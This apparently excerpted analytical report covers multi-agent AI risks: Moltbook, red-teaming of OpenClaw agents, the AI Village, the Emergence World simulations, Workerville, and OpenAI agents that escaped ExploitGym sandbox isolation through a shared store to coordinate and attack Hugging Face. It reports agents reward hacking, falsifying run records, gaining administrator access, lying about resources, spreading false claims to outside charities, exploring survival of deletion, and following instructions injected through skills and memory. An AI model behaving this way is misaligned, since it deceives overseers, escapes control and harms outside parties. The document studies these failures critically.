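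The lack of incidents was weak evidence of safety because there had been few chances for one to occur. If each population had a 5% chance of a serious incident, there would still be about a 21% chance that 30 populations all avoided one. The argument that agents were too unreliable to be dangerous could hold only until they improved, and unreliable agents can do harm by miscoordinating. The point that the mechanisms are old is largely right, but a petrol-pricing program can only change prices, whereas an agent with shell access and an email account can respond to a message in ways its designer never considered. Its owner can also cheaply make a thousand copies of it.

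The sceptics' strongest question was how much interaction added to the risks of individual agents, which few of the examples measured. The driving experiment came close, but the war game did not compare its agents with the same models making decisions alone.

### Predictions that later events could test

Many of the predictions were only that something "could" happen, with no date, so no event could prove them wrong. It would also be hard to attribute a gradual loss of trust in elections to a swarm, because such a loss has many possible causes and a successful swarm would try to stay hidden. Other predictions were specific enough to check, at least in part.

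| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A group can gain a dangerous ability that its members lack (Hammond and colleagues) | The group succeeds at a harmful task that every member fails alone | One agent succeeds alone when it has the same tools and enough time |
| Better models will miscoordinate less but may collude more (Hammond and colleagues) | Newer models get more hidden messages past equally capable checkers | Checkers improve faster than the models that hide messages |
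| General ability may appear first in a network (Tomašev and colleagues) | A network routinely solves tasks in many fields that no member can solve | A single model becomes general first |
| One operator could run thousands of lasting personas (Schroeder and colleagues) | Investigators trace such a network to one operator | Large campaigns still need large human staffs |
| The rules of interaction can cause herding (*Agentic Microphysics*) | Herding falls when designers hide likes or shuffle the feed | Herding stays the same after those changes |

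Many agents will succeed more often than a single agent even if they never communicate, so a fair test of a group's abilities would compare the group with the same number of agents working separately, using the same tools and computing power.

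## Early 2026: agents with names and memories on the open internet

OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into an always-on assistant, appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Thousands of people began running their own agents, many of them with OpenClaw. By late January 2026 these agents had their own social network, Moltbook. Within days, agents there seemed to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete, but researchers still disagree about how much of this the agents did on their own.

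### How OpenClaw keeps an agent going

OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer or on a rented server and connects a model to chat apps, email and a shell. On a personal computer, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues point out in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the agent can by default reach all the owner's files, login details and services. Its character and memories are in a folder of text files:

- SOUL.md describes its persona, tone and limits.
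- IDENTITY.md gives its name, and USER.md describes its owner.
- AGENTS.md contains its working instructions.
- MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, alongside a separate log for each day.

Each new instance receives or reads these files before it starts work, so it has the name, manner and notes of the previous instance. The agent can also edit the files, including its own instructions, unless the owner prevents it.

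Two kinds of scheduled wake-up let the agent act when nobody has written to it. A heartbeat, by default every 30 minutes, prompts the model to go through a checklist, which might include answering new email. A cron job runs at a set time, for example to send a summary of the news at 7 a.m. Owners can also install skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. The model may also follow harmful instructions in a skill written by a stranger. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schmotz and colleagues in which simple instructions hidden in skills made agents leak data.

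The model an OpenClaw agent runs on is a setting. According to OpenClaw's documentation, if a provider withdraws the chosen model, the software falls back to another one that the owner has configured. The agent keeps its name, notes, accounts and reputation, but its behaviour may change.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, measured how much it changes. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and changed either the persona file, the model or the working instructions. These are five of the 13:

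| Agent | Average words per post or comment | Forums used |
|---|---|---|
| Default persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 8 |
| Default persona, GPT-5.4 | 96 | 1 |
| Default persona, Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 5 |
| "Oracle" persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 5 |
| "Explainer" persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 9 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file matters most. But they chose personas that were as different as possible, which favours that conclusion, and they ran only one agent of each kind. The table also shows that changing the model can make a big difference, since the default agent never left the general forum with GPT-5.4 but used eight forums with Gemini. The experiment didn't test whether a strong persona such as Oracle would persist if the model changed.

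### The rise and decline of Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like site where agents post, comment and vote in forums on particular topics. Humans are "welcome to observe", in the words of its slogan. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered in the first 72 hours, and that by 31 January they were writing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Screenshots of "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans, and of an apparent secret language spread worldwide. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

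Within days, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. It contained about 1.5 million of the agents' login keys, and the news site 404 Media reported that people could post as any agent. The database also showed that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook closed for about 44 hours and made every agent log in again.

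Most of the 1.5 million registered agents never wrote anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909, about 12%, that posted or commented between the launch and 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February, and Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). By October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day but only a few dozen new agents.

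### Did the agents influence one another?

Agents on Moltbook behaved like a human crowd in some ways, but not in how they voted. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, and found that a few posts attracted most of the discussion. A ten-hour-old post received new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, a decline similar to that on Twitter. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes. The researchers excluded the posts that spam bots had flooded, which were less than 1% of all posts but held about half the comments.

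These patterns are weak evidence that agents changed one another. Moltbook's feed can rank posts by votes, so agents that comment on whatever is at the top will make popular posts more popular, even if they remember nothing afterwards.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting change in individual agents. They took each agent's posts ten at a time and checked whether the next ten were closer in meaning to the posts with the most votes than to those with the fewest. The agents' posts shifted toward the popular ones no more than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either. The most influential agents changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on the site who the influential users were, the agents disagreed and often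 named users that didn't exist.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*. They followed 148,000 agents through the first month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each forum's norms and enforced those norms on others.

Part of this conflict may disappear once we distinguish forums from their members. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 100 days of data from 42 forums. The forums' vocabularies grew steadily further apart, yet the agents that stayed longest did not change how they wrote. Newcomers tended to join forums they already matched, and agents that fitted in stayed active for longer. A forum can therefore develop a norm without any agent adapting to it. Results varied between forums, with 12 becoming significantly more uniform and eight becoming less so. This sorting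 also doesn't explain why Feng and colleagues found that agents responded to rewards while Li, Li and Zhou found that they did not.

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* assumes that Moltbook's agents have no memory of their own past, but OpenClaw agents have memory files. Their stability is more likely due to the software, which gives every new instance of an agent the same persona. Their styles were distinctive. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a program correctly identified a text's author 89.6% of the time for Moltbook agents and 45.8% for Reddit users.

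Stable habits do not protect an agent from other agents' influence. *Got a Secret?* (2026) argues that a group's norms can influence an agent that has not absorbed them, because having the text in its context is enough. If a post persuades an agent to reveal a password, the password is exposed even if the agent's writing is unchanged a week later.

### Telling an emergent pattern from a prompted one

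Li used 226,938 posts from the first two weeks to try to work out which agents had acted without human prompting. Moltbook's skill file had instructions for agents to visit about every four hours, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person can prompt one at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classed the 15.3% of agents below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as influenced by humans. The rest were unclear.

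Li then traced six kinds of viral post. None had started with a clearly autonomous agent, and the first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents that posted at irregular times. Agents often wrote about "my human", but Moltbook's skill file had suggested the phrase. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments, and there is strong evidence that they were a bot farm. They posted almost all of these comments on 5 February, and when several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds.

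The timing evidence is much weaker for ordinary agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time will score about √(1 − p). If p is 0.5, it scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though no person intervened. The method therefore probably undercounts autonomous agents. Skipping wake-ups at random can't push the score above 1, but the 44-hour shutdown might. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would score about 1.02, unless Li excluded the gap. The method could also overcount autonomous agents, because an owner can write "start a religion" in an agent's instructions and leave it to post on a perfect schedule.

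Li mainly checked which agents came back first after the shutdown, but the paper gives two incompatible accounts of the result. In one, agents with irregular timing returned first because their owners were there to log them in. In the other, agents with regular timing resumed before the humans did. Li also found that posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts after the restart, and took this as a sign that people had been responsible for them, though such posts may simply have gone out of fashion.

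*Behind the Prompt* (2026) explains that a single post can't show whether an agent itself decided what to write, because its owner could have privately told it to write exactly that. Timing sometimes helps, for example when an agent reacts to an event faster than a person could type an instruction. But an automated agent can still be doing what a person wants. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called eudaemon_0, which wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, often less than a second apart. Most of its posts were about trust between agents, and its regular job was to build a tool for security between agents.

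An investigator trying to show that a pattern was emergent would need the agents' posts, instructions, memory files and private messages from their owners. If none of these mentioned a religion before the first post about one, an owner's prompting would be a less likely explanation. The investigator could then check whether agents that had read about the religion took it up more often than similar agents that had not, and replay some of their runs with the post removed. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) had part of such a record for another population in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Their record included what each agent could see before it wrote, so they could test directly whether agents were copying.

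A pattern can also be partly prompted and partly emergent. A person may have invented Crustafarianism, and agents may then have spread it. The spread matters more than the origin for population-level risk, because if agents spread a message themselves, an attacker needs to write only the first one. Li found that 91% of the viral material was in new posts rather than replies, and interpreted this as a sign that people were broadcasting it. But an agent that reads a post can respond by writing a new one, so the finding doesn't rule out spread between agents.

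### Agents of Chaos: two weeks of trying to break six agents

Shapira and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by running the agents themselves. Their six OpenClaw agents each had a computer, an email account, access to group chats and unrestricted use of the shell. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The aim was to find out what could go wrong, so the results don't show how often those things would happen.

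One experiment began with a false alarm. Two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and Flux's owner panicked and shut it down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop by telling each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used only about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words. Without being told to, the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a cron job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

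In an earlier attempt, Flux mistook its own messages in the group chat for those of a second copy of itself, an error that an agent working alone could not have made. It posted its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to recover.

Bad practices also spread through memory. A researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" for the group chat and save a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the linked web page, and he later added "holidays" with special rules. One of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", called for Ash to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash of the date, it sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash also removed people from the chat because the document listed them as banned. Without being asked, it sent the link to another agent, Jarvis. This exposed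 Jarvis to the researcher's text but did not by itself make Jarvis obey it.

Persistent identity caused a different problem. Ash had disabled its own email program to protect a secret a researcher had told it, and then wrote about this on Moltbook. A stranger's agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing the researcher's password, although the researcher herself had asked for the message to be deleted. This gave Ash a bad reputation among agents its owner had never dealt with.

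Some agents protected one another. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one, called Doug, refused while the other complied. After they read each other's summaries in a shared chat, Doug warned, without being prompted, that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. The other agent agreed to stop carrying out such requests. In another test, an agent refused to publish a fake system update containing hidden instructions meant to spread to other agents.

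Agreement between agents could also mislead them. Doug and the same partner received an email from someone claiming to be their real owner, who said a thief had taken over the owner's chat account. They were right to reject the email, but they checked it by asking the chat account, which the thief would have controlled if the email had been true. They then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation, even though both had relied on that account.

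These cases depended mostly on the agents' memory, tools and identity, and very little on long-term planning. The agents rarely used their scheduled wake-ups to pursue a goal unless someone told them to, and usually asked for instructions instead. Bugs in the scheduling software may have contributed to this, but the researchers saw no improvement after an update.

### The AI Village and its shared false beliefs

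The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, has run for longer than Moltbook. It began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight hours a day. The agents run on models from several companies, and each has its own computer and memory file. Unlike most agents on Moltbook, they work with the same partners towards a common goal for one to three weeks at a time, and every prompt includes recent messages from their group chat. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what Kozobarich saw there as an outside observer.

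The agents have worked together to write a computer game and run a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, but they can also agree too readily. When they discussed what to do with a tool for hiring people, one suggested a scavenger hunt. The others praised each idea and added to it. Within five minutes the plan, which they never carried out, included buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and activities in 24 time zones.

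After every 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. As with the travel agent's hotel note, a conclusion can stay in memory after the doubts about it are lost, and then spread to other agents. Once, the agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When the human organisers told them so, the agents thought the organisers were trying to deceive them. The agents' logs recorded a long search, but this was not evidence that the document existed. One agent later wrote in the Village's history that they had chosen to trust their "collective experience" over the official account.

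Suspicion could spread in the same way. While the agents were building their game, a daily die roll secretly made some of them saboteurs, who had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. An agent running on DeepSeek mistook uneven spacing in GPT-5's code for a secret message, which it decoded as a string of Es and Gs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical fault. The next day an organiser confirmed that the fault was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

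Agents working alone also invent things, and the Village has no such agents for comparison. Kozobarich cites an experiment that tested the influence of other agents more directly. Researchers put agents in discussions where others backed false claims with convincing but bad evidence, and the agents exposed to these claims later recalled them as facts.

The most harmful false belief in the Village spread to people outside it. The agents had built a website that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded this reply as evidence that the tool was useful and noted that they should mention it in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling potential partners that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

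## 2026: simulated societies and workplaces run for days or weeks

Researchers can rerun a simulated town with a different model and compare the results, which nobody can do with Moltbook or the AI Village. They have begun to run such towns for weeks instead of Smallville's two game days. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of one town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

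### Five towns with the same rules

The agents had more than 120 tools and over 40 places to visit. Some tools worked only in certain places; for example, an agent had to be at the town hall to vote. Each agent had three kinds of persistent memory: an automatic record of events, a diary, and a list of its relationships, including how much it trusted each of the other agents.

Agents needed energy to stay alive, and recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by winning grants that the others voted on. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the town voted to remove it. Proposals passed with 70% support, and software then carried them out, so a vote could change the constitution, add a tool or delete an agent. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents had working tools for all three.

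The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini, most of them cheaper than their makers' best. A crime in the table is a successful punch, theft or arson.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 0 | 4 |
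| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 | 0 |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that ran the study. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237 crimes in the mixed town.

Grok's town had a reputation for violence because it died out so quickly, but its crime rate was about the same as that of Gemini's town, where all the agents survived. Both had roughly 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but died because they didn't do what was needed to get energy. A town's crime rate was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would last.

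The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, although they had been instructed not to vote for everything. They passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction. In the mixed town, just over half the votes were in favour. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. In a typical lie, an agent told others that it had no credits left and was about to die, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The count is higher than the number of separate lies, because a lie sent to five agents counts as five.

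Agents rarely completed the corrupt deals they attempted. Those in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two such trades went through across all five towns, and no agent completed a bribe.

### Did the agents corrupt one another?

In its post, Emergence AI reports that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. It concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours, which the paper calls normative drift.

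The evidence is one episode in the mixed town, which had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Lovely committed no crimes. On day 10, Kade threatened an agent called Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. The threat and the two thefts were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the threat isn't a crime under the paper's definition.

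Kade may have been retaliating rather than learning a norm. Retaliation would have depended on memory and identity, since Kade had to remember the fires and know who had set them. Nobody burned Kade's home in the all-Claude town, so comparing the two towns can't show which explanation is right. Testing Kade alone against a scripted arsonist would help. If Kade stole from the arsonist there too, a single-agent test could have found the problem.

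Grok agents changed much more, with violations making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, but the roles assigned to Grok also differed between the towns. The first fight in the Grok town was between Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, and Anchor, a "conflict mediator" whose role description recommended physical confrontation. In the mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini, so Blackbox had a different opponent. A fairer comparison would use the same model in the same role in both towns, as the paper does for Kade.

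By the paper's count, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town. Gemini agents broke the rules nearly as often there (4.2% of actions) as among themselves (5.3%). For these agents, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than which other agents were in the town.

### How far to trust the towns

The setting encouraged drama. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and their instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, though they also described violence as criminal. The arson tool's description limited its use to when the character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This makes the crime rates a poor guide to agents in an office, which have no reason to be violent. It can't explain why the models behaved so differently, because all five towns had the same instructions.

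The instructions also make some of the company's best-known stories less surprising. Mira's role was to run social experiments on other agents, and its prompt promised secrets "in Emergence World and beyond". The post describes Mira testing whether billboard messages could manipulate the human operators, and presents this as behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed. In another story, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which its diary called "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". In the mixed town, surviving agents spent days preparing to welcome a new agent called Lux, which the town hall had marked as created but which never appeared. Each of these events happened in a single run, and nobody has reported how often similar events happen in other runs.

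The researchers ran each version of the town several times but published figures from one run of each. They report that the repeats had the same overall outcome but different numbers. The ten agents in a town can't be treated as ten independent tests because they affect one another; one punch can start a fight among several of them. The comparison between models is still controlled, and a gap as large as 0 crimes against 683 is unlikely to be luck if the repeats agreed. Smaller differences, such as 12 new constitutional articles against 15, mean very little.

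The results also depend on how events were coded. Software counted crimes from the tools that agents used, which left little room for judgement, but the paper still gives two different figures for Flora's arsons, 28 and 56. For lies, a Gemini model flagged suspicious messages and the researchers checked them against the town's records. Of 81 flags, 14 were wrong and 17 were impossible to check. Some of the wrong flags were on truthful complaints about real crimes.

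The researchers also gave each town an overall label, but they applied their definitions loosely. They defined "collapse" as losing more than half the agents, yet labelled the mixed town "complexity" even though seven of its ten agents died. The label they gave the GPT-5-mini town was supposed to apply only when the population was intact.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the subject. According to AI Engineer, the company licenses agents to customers and charges extra to customise them. The company's post ends by arguing that AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, and it has promoted its own results in verified code. CoverageBook's *Emergence coverage*, a list of the company's press, includes 47 pieces about the first study and 42 about the second, alongside product launches. The commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the stories the company chose to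 publicise, but less of a reason to doubt the crime counts, since the researchers released their prompts and logs.

### Emergence World 2: rumours, phishing and a vote to kill

In September 2026, the company announced a second study with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It ran for 16 days and added a central bank and a reputation system. In press coverage, Barkley (2026) counted seven simulated worlds in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, while Angelo (2026) counted eight in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes 80 agents in eight worlds, seven that each ran on one model and one that mixed them, so Barkley probably left out the mixed world.

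This time the researchers staged shocks, including a phishing test in which malicious instructions misled a group of ten agents, according to 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, a Ukrainian summary of the coverage. The agents leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in others, and the simulated central bank ended up in flames. Tools let the agents act on the deceptive message, and communication between them spread the damage. To measure how much the group added, the researchers would need to compare how readily agents obeyed the instructions when they came from another agent and when they came directly from the attacker.

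The Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация* describes another shock, a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. Barkley writes that agents who believed humans might end the experiment explored ways to survive deletion. Exploring such methods is not the same as carrying them out, and the threat was part of the experiment.

In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" an agent. Similarly, agents in the AI Village voted out GPT-5 over a secret message that didn't exist. Showing that the false information caused the vote to "kill" the agent would take a comparison with a similar world in which nobody spread it. The vote shows that a group of agents can do this, but without that comparison we can't tell how likely it is.

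According to the Bulgarian report, the all-Grok world again ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. If this is correct, a newer Grok model failed in much the same way as the old one, and the two runs together are better evidence than either alone.

Most headlines were about the agents' language. In the first days, human reviewers could not follow about 55% of messages from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI agents and over 40% from Claude agents. For DeepSeek agents it was about 20%, and Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly easy to understand. Claude agents used "name-first" to mean taking personal responsibility for a claim. In the mixed world, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean a check by someone with no stake in the result.

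SmarterArticles argues that this was compression rather than a secret code, because a reader who learns the terms can work out the sentences. That fits the examples well, since the phrases are conventions like the names in the naming game, and a group that works together for two weeks has good reason to shorten what it says often. The company's co-founder Satya Nitta told reporters that the agents were trying to be less transparent, but unfamiliar shorthand doesn't establish this. His claim would be more convincing if the agents used more shorthand when they thought people were reading, but in September the company had not yet released the full transcripts that outsiders would need to check.

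Even if agents aren't hiding anything, a monitor that reads one message at a time may miss the meaning of shorthand they agreed on a week earlier.

### Groups with work to do

The towns had no common task, whereas most companies deploy agents to get a job done. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied groups that competed for shared resources, passed work from one agent to the next, or combined their judgements into a decision. It reports collusion-like coordination, conformity, deference to authority and agents failing in their assigned roles, though no agents were instructed to behave this way. It concludes that existing safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent these failures.

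This is plausible when agents pass work to one another. Suppose one agent drafts a budget and a second approves it. Each relies on the other to check the figures, so neither does. A filter that looks for harmful content in each agent's output won't catch this. The remedy is to change the procedure, for example by making the second agent recalculate the totals before it sees the first agent's answer. The paper calls for this kind of mechanism-level safety design. The strongest evidence for its claim would be groups that still fail when every member has its safeguards on and passes the same test alone.

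*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares groups of agents with single agents and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. One possible reason for the lower alignment is divided responsibility, since an agent that sees only its own part of a job may not notice that the whole is harmful. This happened in 2024, when researchers gave Claude 3 Opus the innocent-looking parts of a harmful program.

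### Workerville: pressure from bosses, colleagues and memories

The most carefully controlled of these experiments put one agent under social pressure. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave a worker agent 210 office tasks that each contained a risk, such as a request for restricted information. The worker ran on OpenClaw, with a simulated user as its supervisor, other agents as colleagues, and a memory of past events. The researchers could make the supervisor, the colleagues and the memory each good, neutral or bad, and they tested 16 of the 27 possible combinations on every task with six models.

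They recorded whether the worker disclosed something without authority, did something destructive or did its work badly. When all three influences were neutral, at least one of these happened in 26.7% of runs. The next table shows how much the rate rose when one influence changed from good to bad and the other two stayed neutral.

| Influence | Good version | Bad version | Rise in unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
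| Supervisor | Supports the worker and insists on approval | Demands quick results and asks it to skip checks | 42.7 percentage points |
| Colleagues | Warn against unsafe requests | Treat shortcuts as normal | 39.8 percentage points |
| Memory | Past caution paid off | Resentment, or a habit of acting first | 33.5 percentage points |

The rate moved in the same direction for all six models each time, but by very different amounts. Going from a neutral supervisor to a bad one raised it from 30.0% to 74.8% for GPT-5.2, but only from 12.9% to 21.4% for Tencent's HY-3.

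Luo and colleagues compare these effects with research on human employees, who behave worse under abusive managers. The comparison is loose, since the bad supervisor could ask outright for restricted material or a risky operation, and much of the effect may simply be obedience. The researchers also warn that agents don't feel injustice or take revenge as people do.

Good influences also did not reliably cancel out bad ones. Adding bad colleagues under a supportive supervisor raised the rate of misbehavior by 38.9 points, while adding good colleagues under a bad supervisor lowered it by only 5.8 points, and only three of the six models improved. When the worker had bad memories, adding both a good supervisor and good colleagues raised the rate by 14.5 points. This happened with every model, and nobody has explained it.

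Adding more bad influences did not always increase unauthorised disclosure, which occurred in 16.5% of runs with none, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with three. The researchers suggest that a third bad influence may add little new pressure and may conflict with the others. Another possibility is that the models treat it as a warning sign when everyone around them recommends the same bad idea.

The neutral version of Workerville also has a supervisor and colleagues, so the experiment doesn't compare an organisation with a lone agent. Only the worker could use tools, and the experiment didn't test whether a worker that gave in would then pressure others. In that sense it tests a single agent, though much more realistically than a test without colleagues would.

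Its results do suggest how misconduct could grow in a population. Suppose an agent misbehaves 15% of the time when its colleagues all behave well, and 55% of the time when they all behave badly, a gap close to the one in the table. Suppose also that the effect is proportional to the share p of colleagues who misbehave. The group then settles where

p = 0.15 + 0.40p

which gives p = 0.25. A test of one agent among well-behaved colleagues would find a rate of 15%, but a whole group of such agents would reach 25%. The true figure could be lower, because Workerville's bad colleagues actively encouraged misconduct, and an agent that merely takes a shortcut may influence others less.

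## May to July 2026: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its newest models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, each in its own sandbox, with no access to the internet or to one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of those attacked Hugging Face.

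OpenAI and METR each released an account of the incident on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and a longer technical report gives the dates and times. For METR's account, two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices.

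### The first message board

Agents in the sandboxes sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store called Artifactory. Many sandboxes used the same store, and agents could write to it as well as read from it, which made it a shared channel that OpenAI hadn't intended.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store asking for the file, in case another agent had it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. By 26 May, some had used information from the notes to reach the internet.

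According to OpenAI's technical report, one of the company's teams noticed in late May that an agent was using the board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access. By 6 July, staff had rebuilt the store, which also wiped the board. The leaders of the response did not understand that agents had been communicating through it, or why that mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

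### A new board on 8 July

The next board began with an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its ExploitGym task. On 8 July it found that it could create folders in the rebuilt store. Within seven hours it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents. At about 23:00 UTC it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Within three hours of the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Some agents had started a different board about five hours before the request, but this one soon overtook it.

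About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers use, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test. Most of the agents on the board were there because they were stuck. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

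Within four hours, the agents had found and confirmed a way to work out the flag for any task. But some of them had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a scorer that also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed. The agents didn't know this and spent days looking for ways around the check. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Along the way, agents exploited flaws in several organisations' software and tried to falsify the records of their own runs.

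### How the agents rebuilt what isolation had taken away

The test gave the agents tools, because an agent can't hack without a computer. The agents used the board to keep a memory that outlasted their run, to have a name that others could recognise and to plan together, none of which the test had provided for.

Anything an agent posted stayed on the board after its run ended. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly to share information or ideas. The board also helped agents during their runs, because the sandboxes sometimes restarted from an earlier state, which erased an agent's recent memory but not its posts. One agent found messages it did not remember sending. Others began to save copies of their notes on the board in case they lost their memory too.

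The most important transfer of memory took place on the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message. A new agent told PHASEONE10841 that it had the same task and a much larger compute budget, and asked for the older agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer chose a similar name, part of which OpenAI has redacted. The two agents ran at the same time for a while, and PHASEONE10841 was still testing other agents' discoveries later that day.

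The successor inherited a mistake along with the notes. According to PHASEONE10841, the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained its flag. This claim came from the published paper, and nobody had confirmed that it applied to OpenAI's test, but much of the successor's later work depended on it. The travel agent's note about hotels contained a similar mistake.

Agents chose their own names, often based on task numbers. For example, 23619B and 23619E were working on the same task. Names let agents reply to one another and ask a particular agent for help. METR counted nearly 25,000 messages that named a sender or recipient, and considers this an underestimate. It traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that a name usually referred to a single agent, though nothing prevented an agent from posting under another agent's name.

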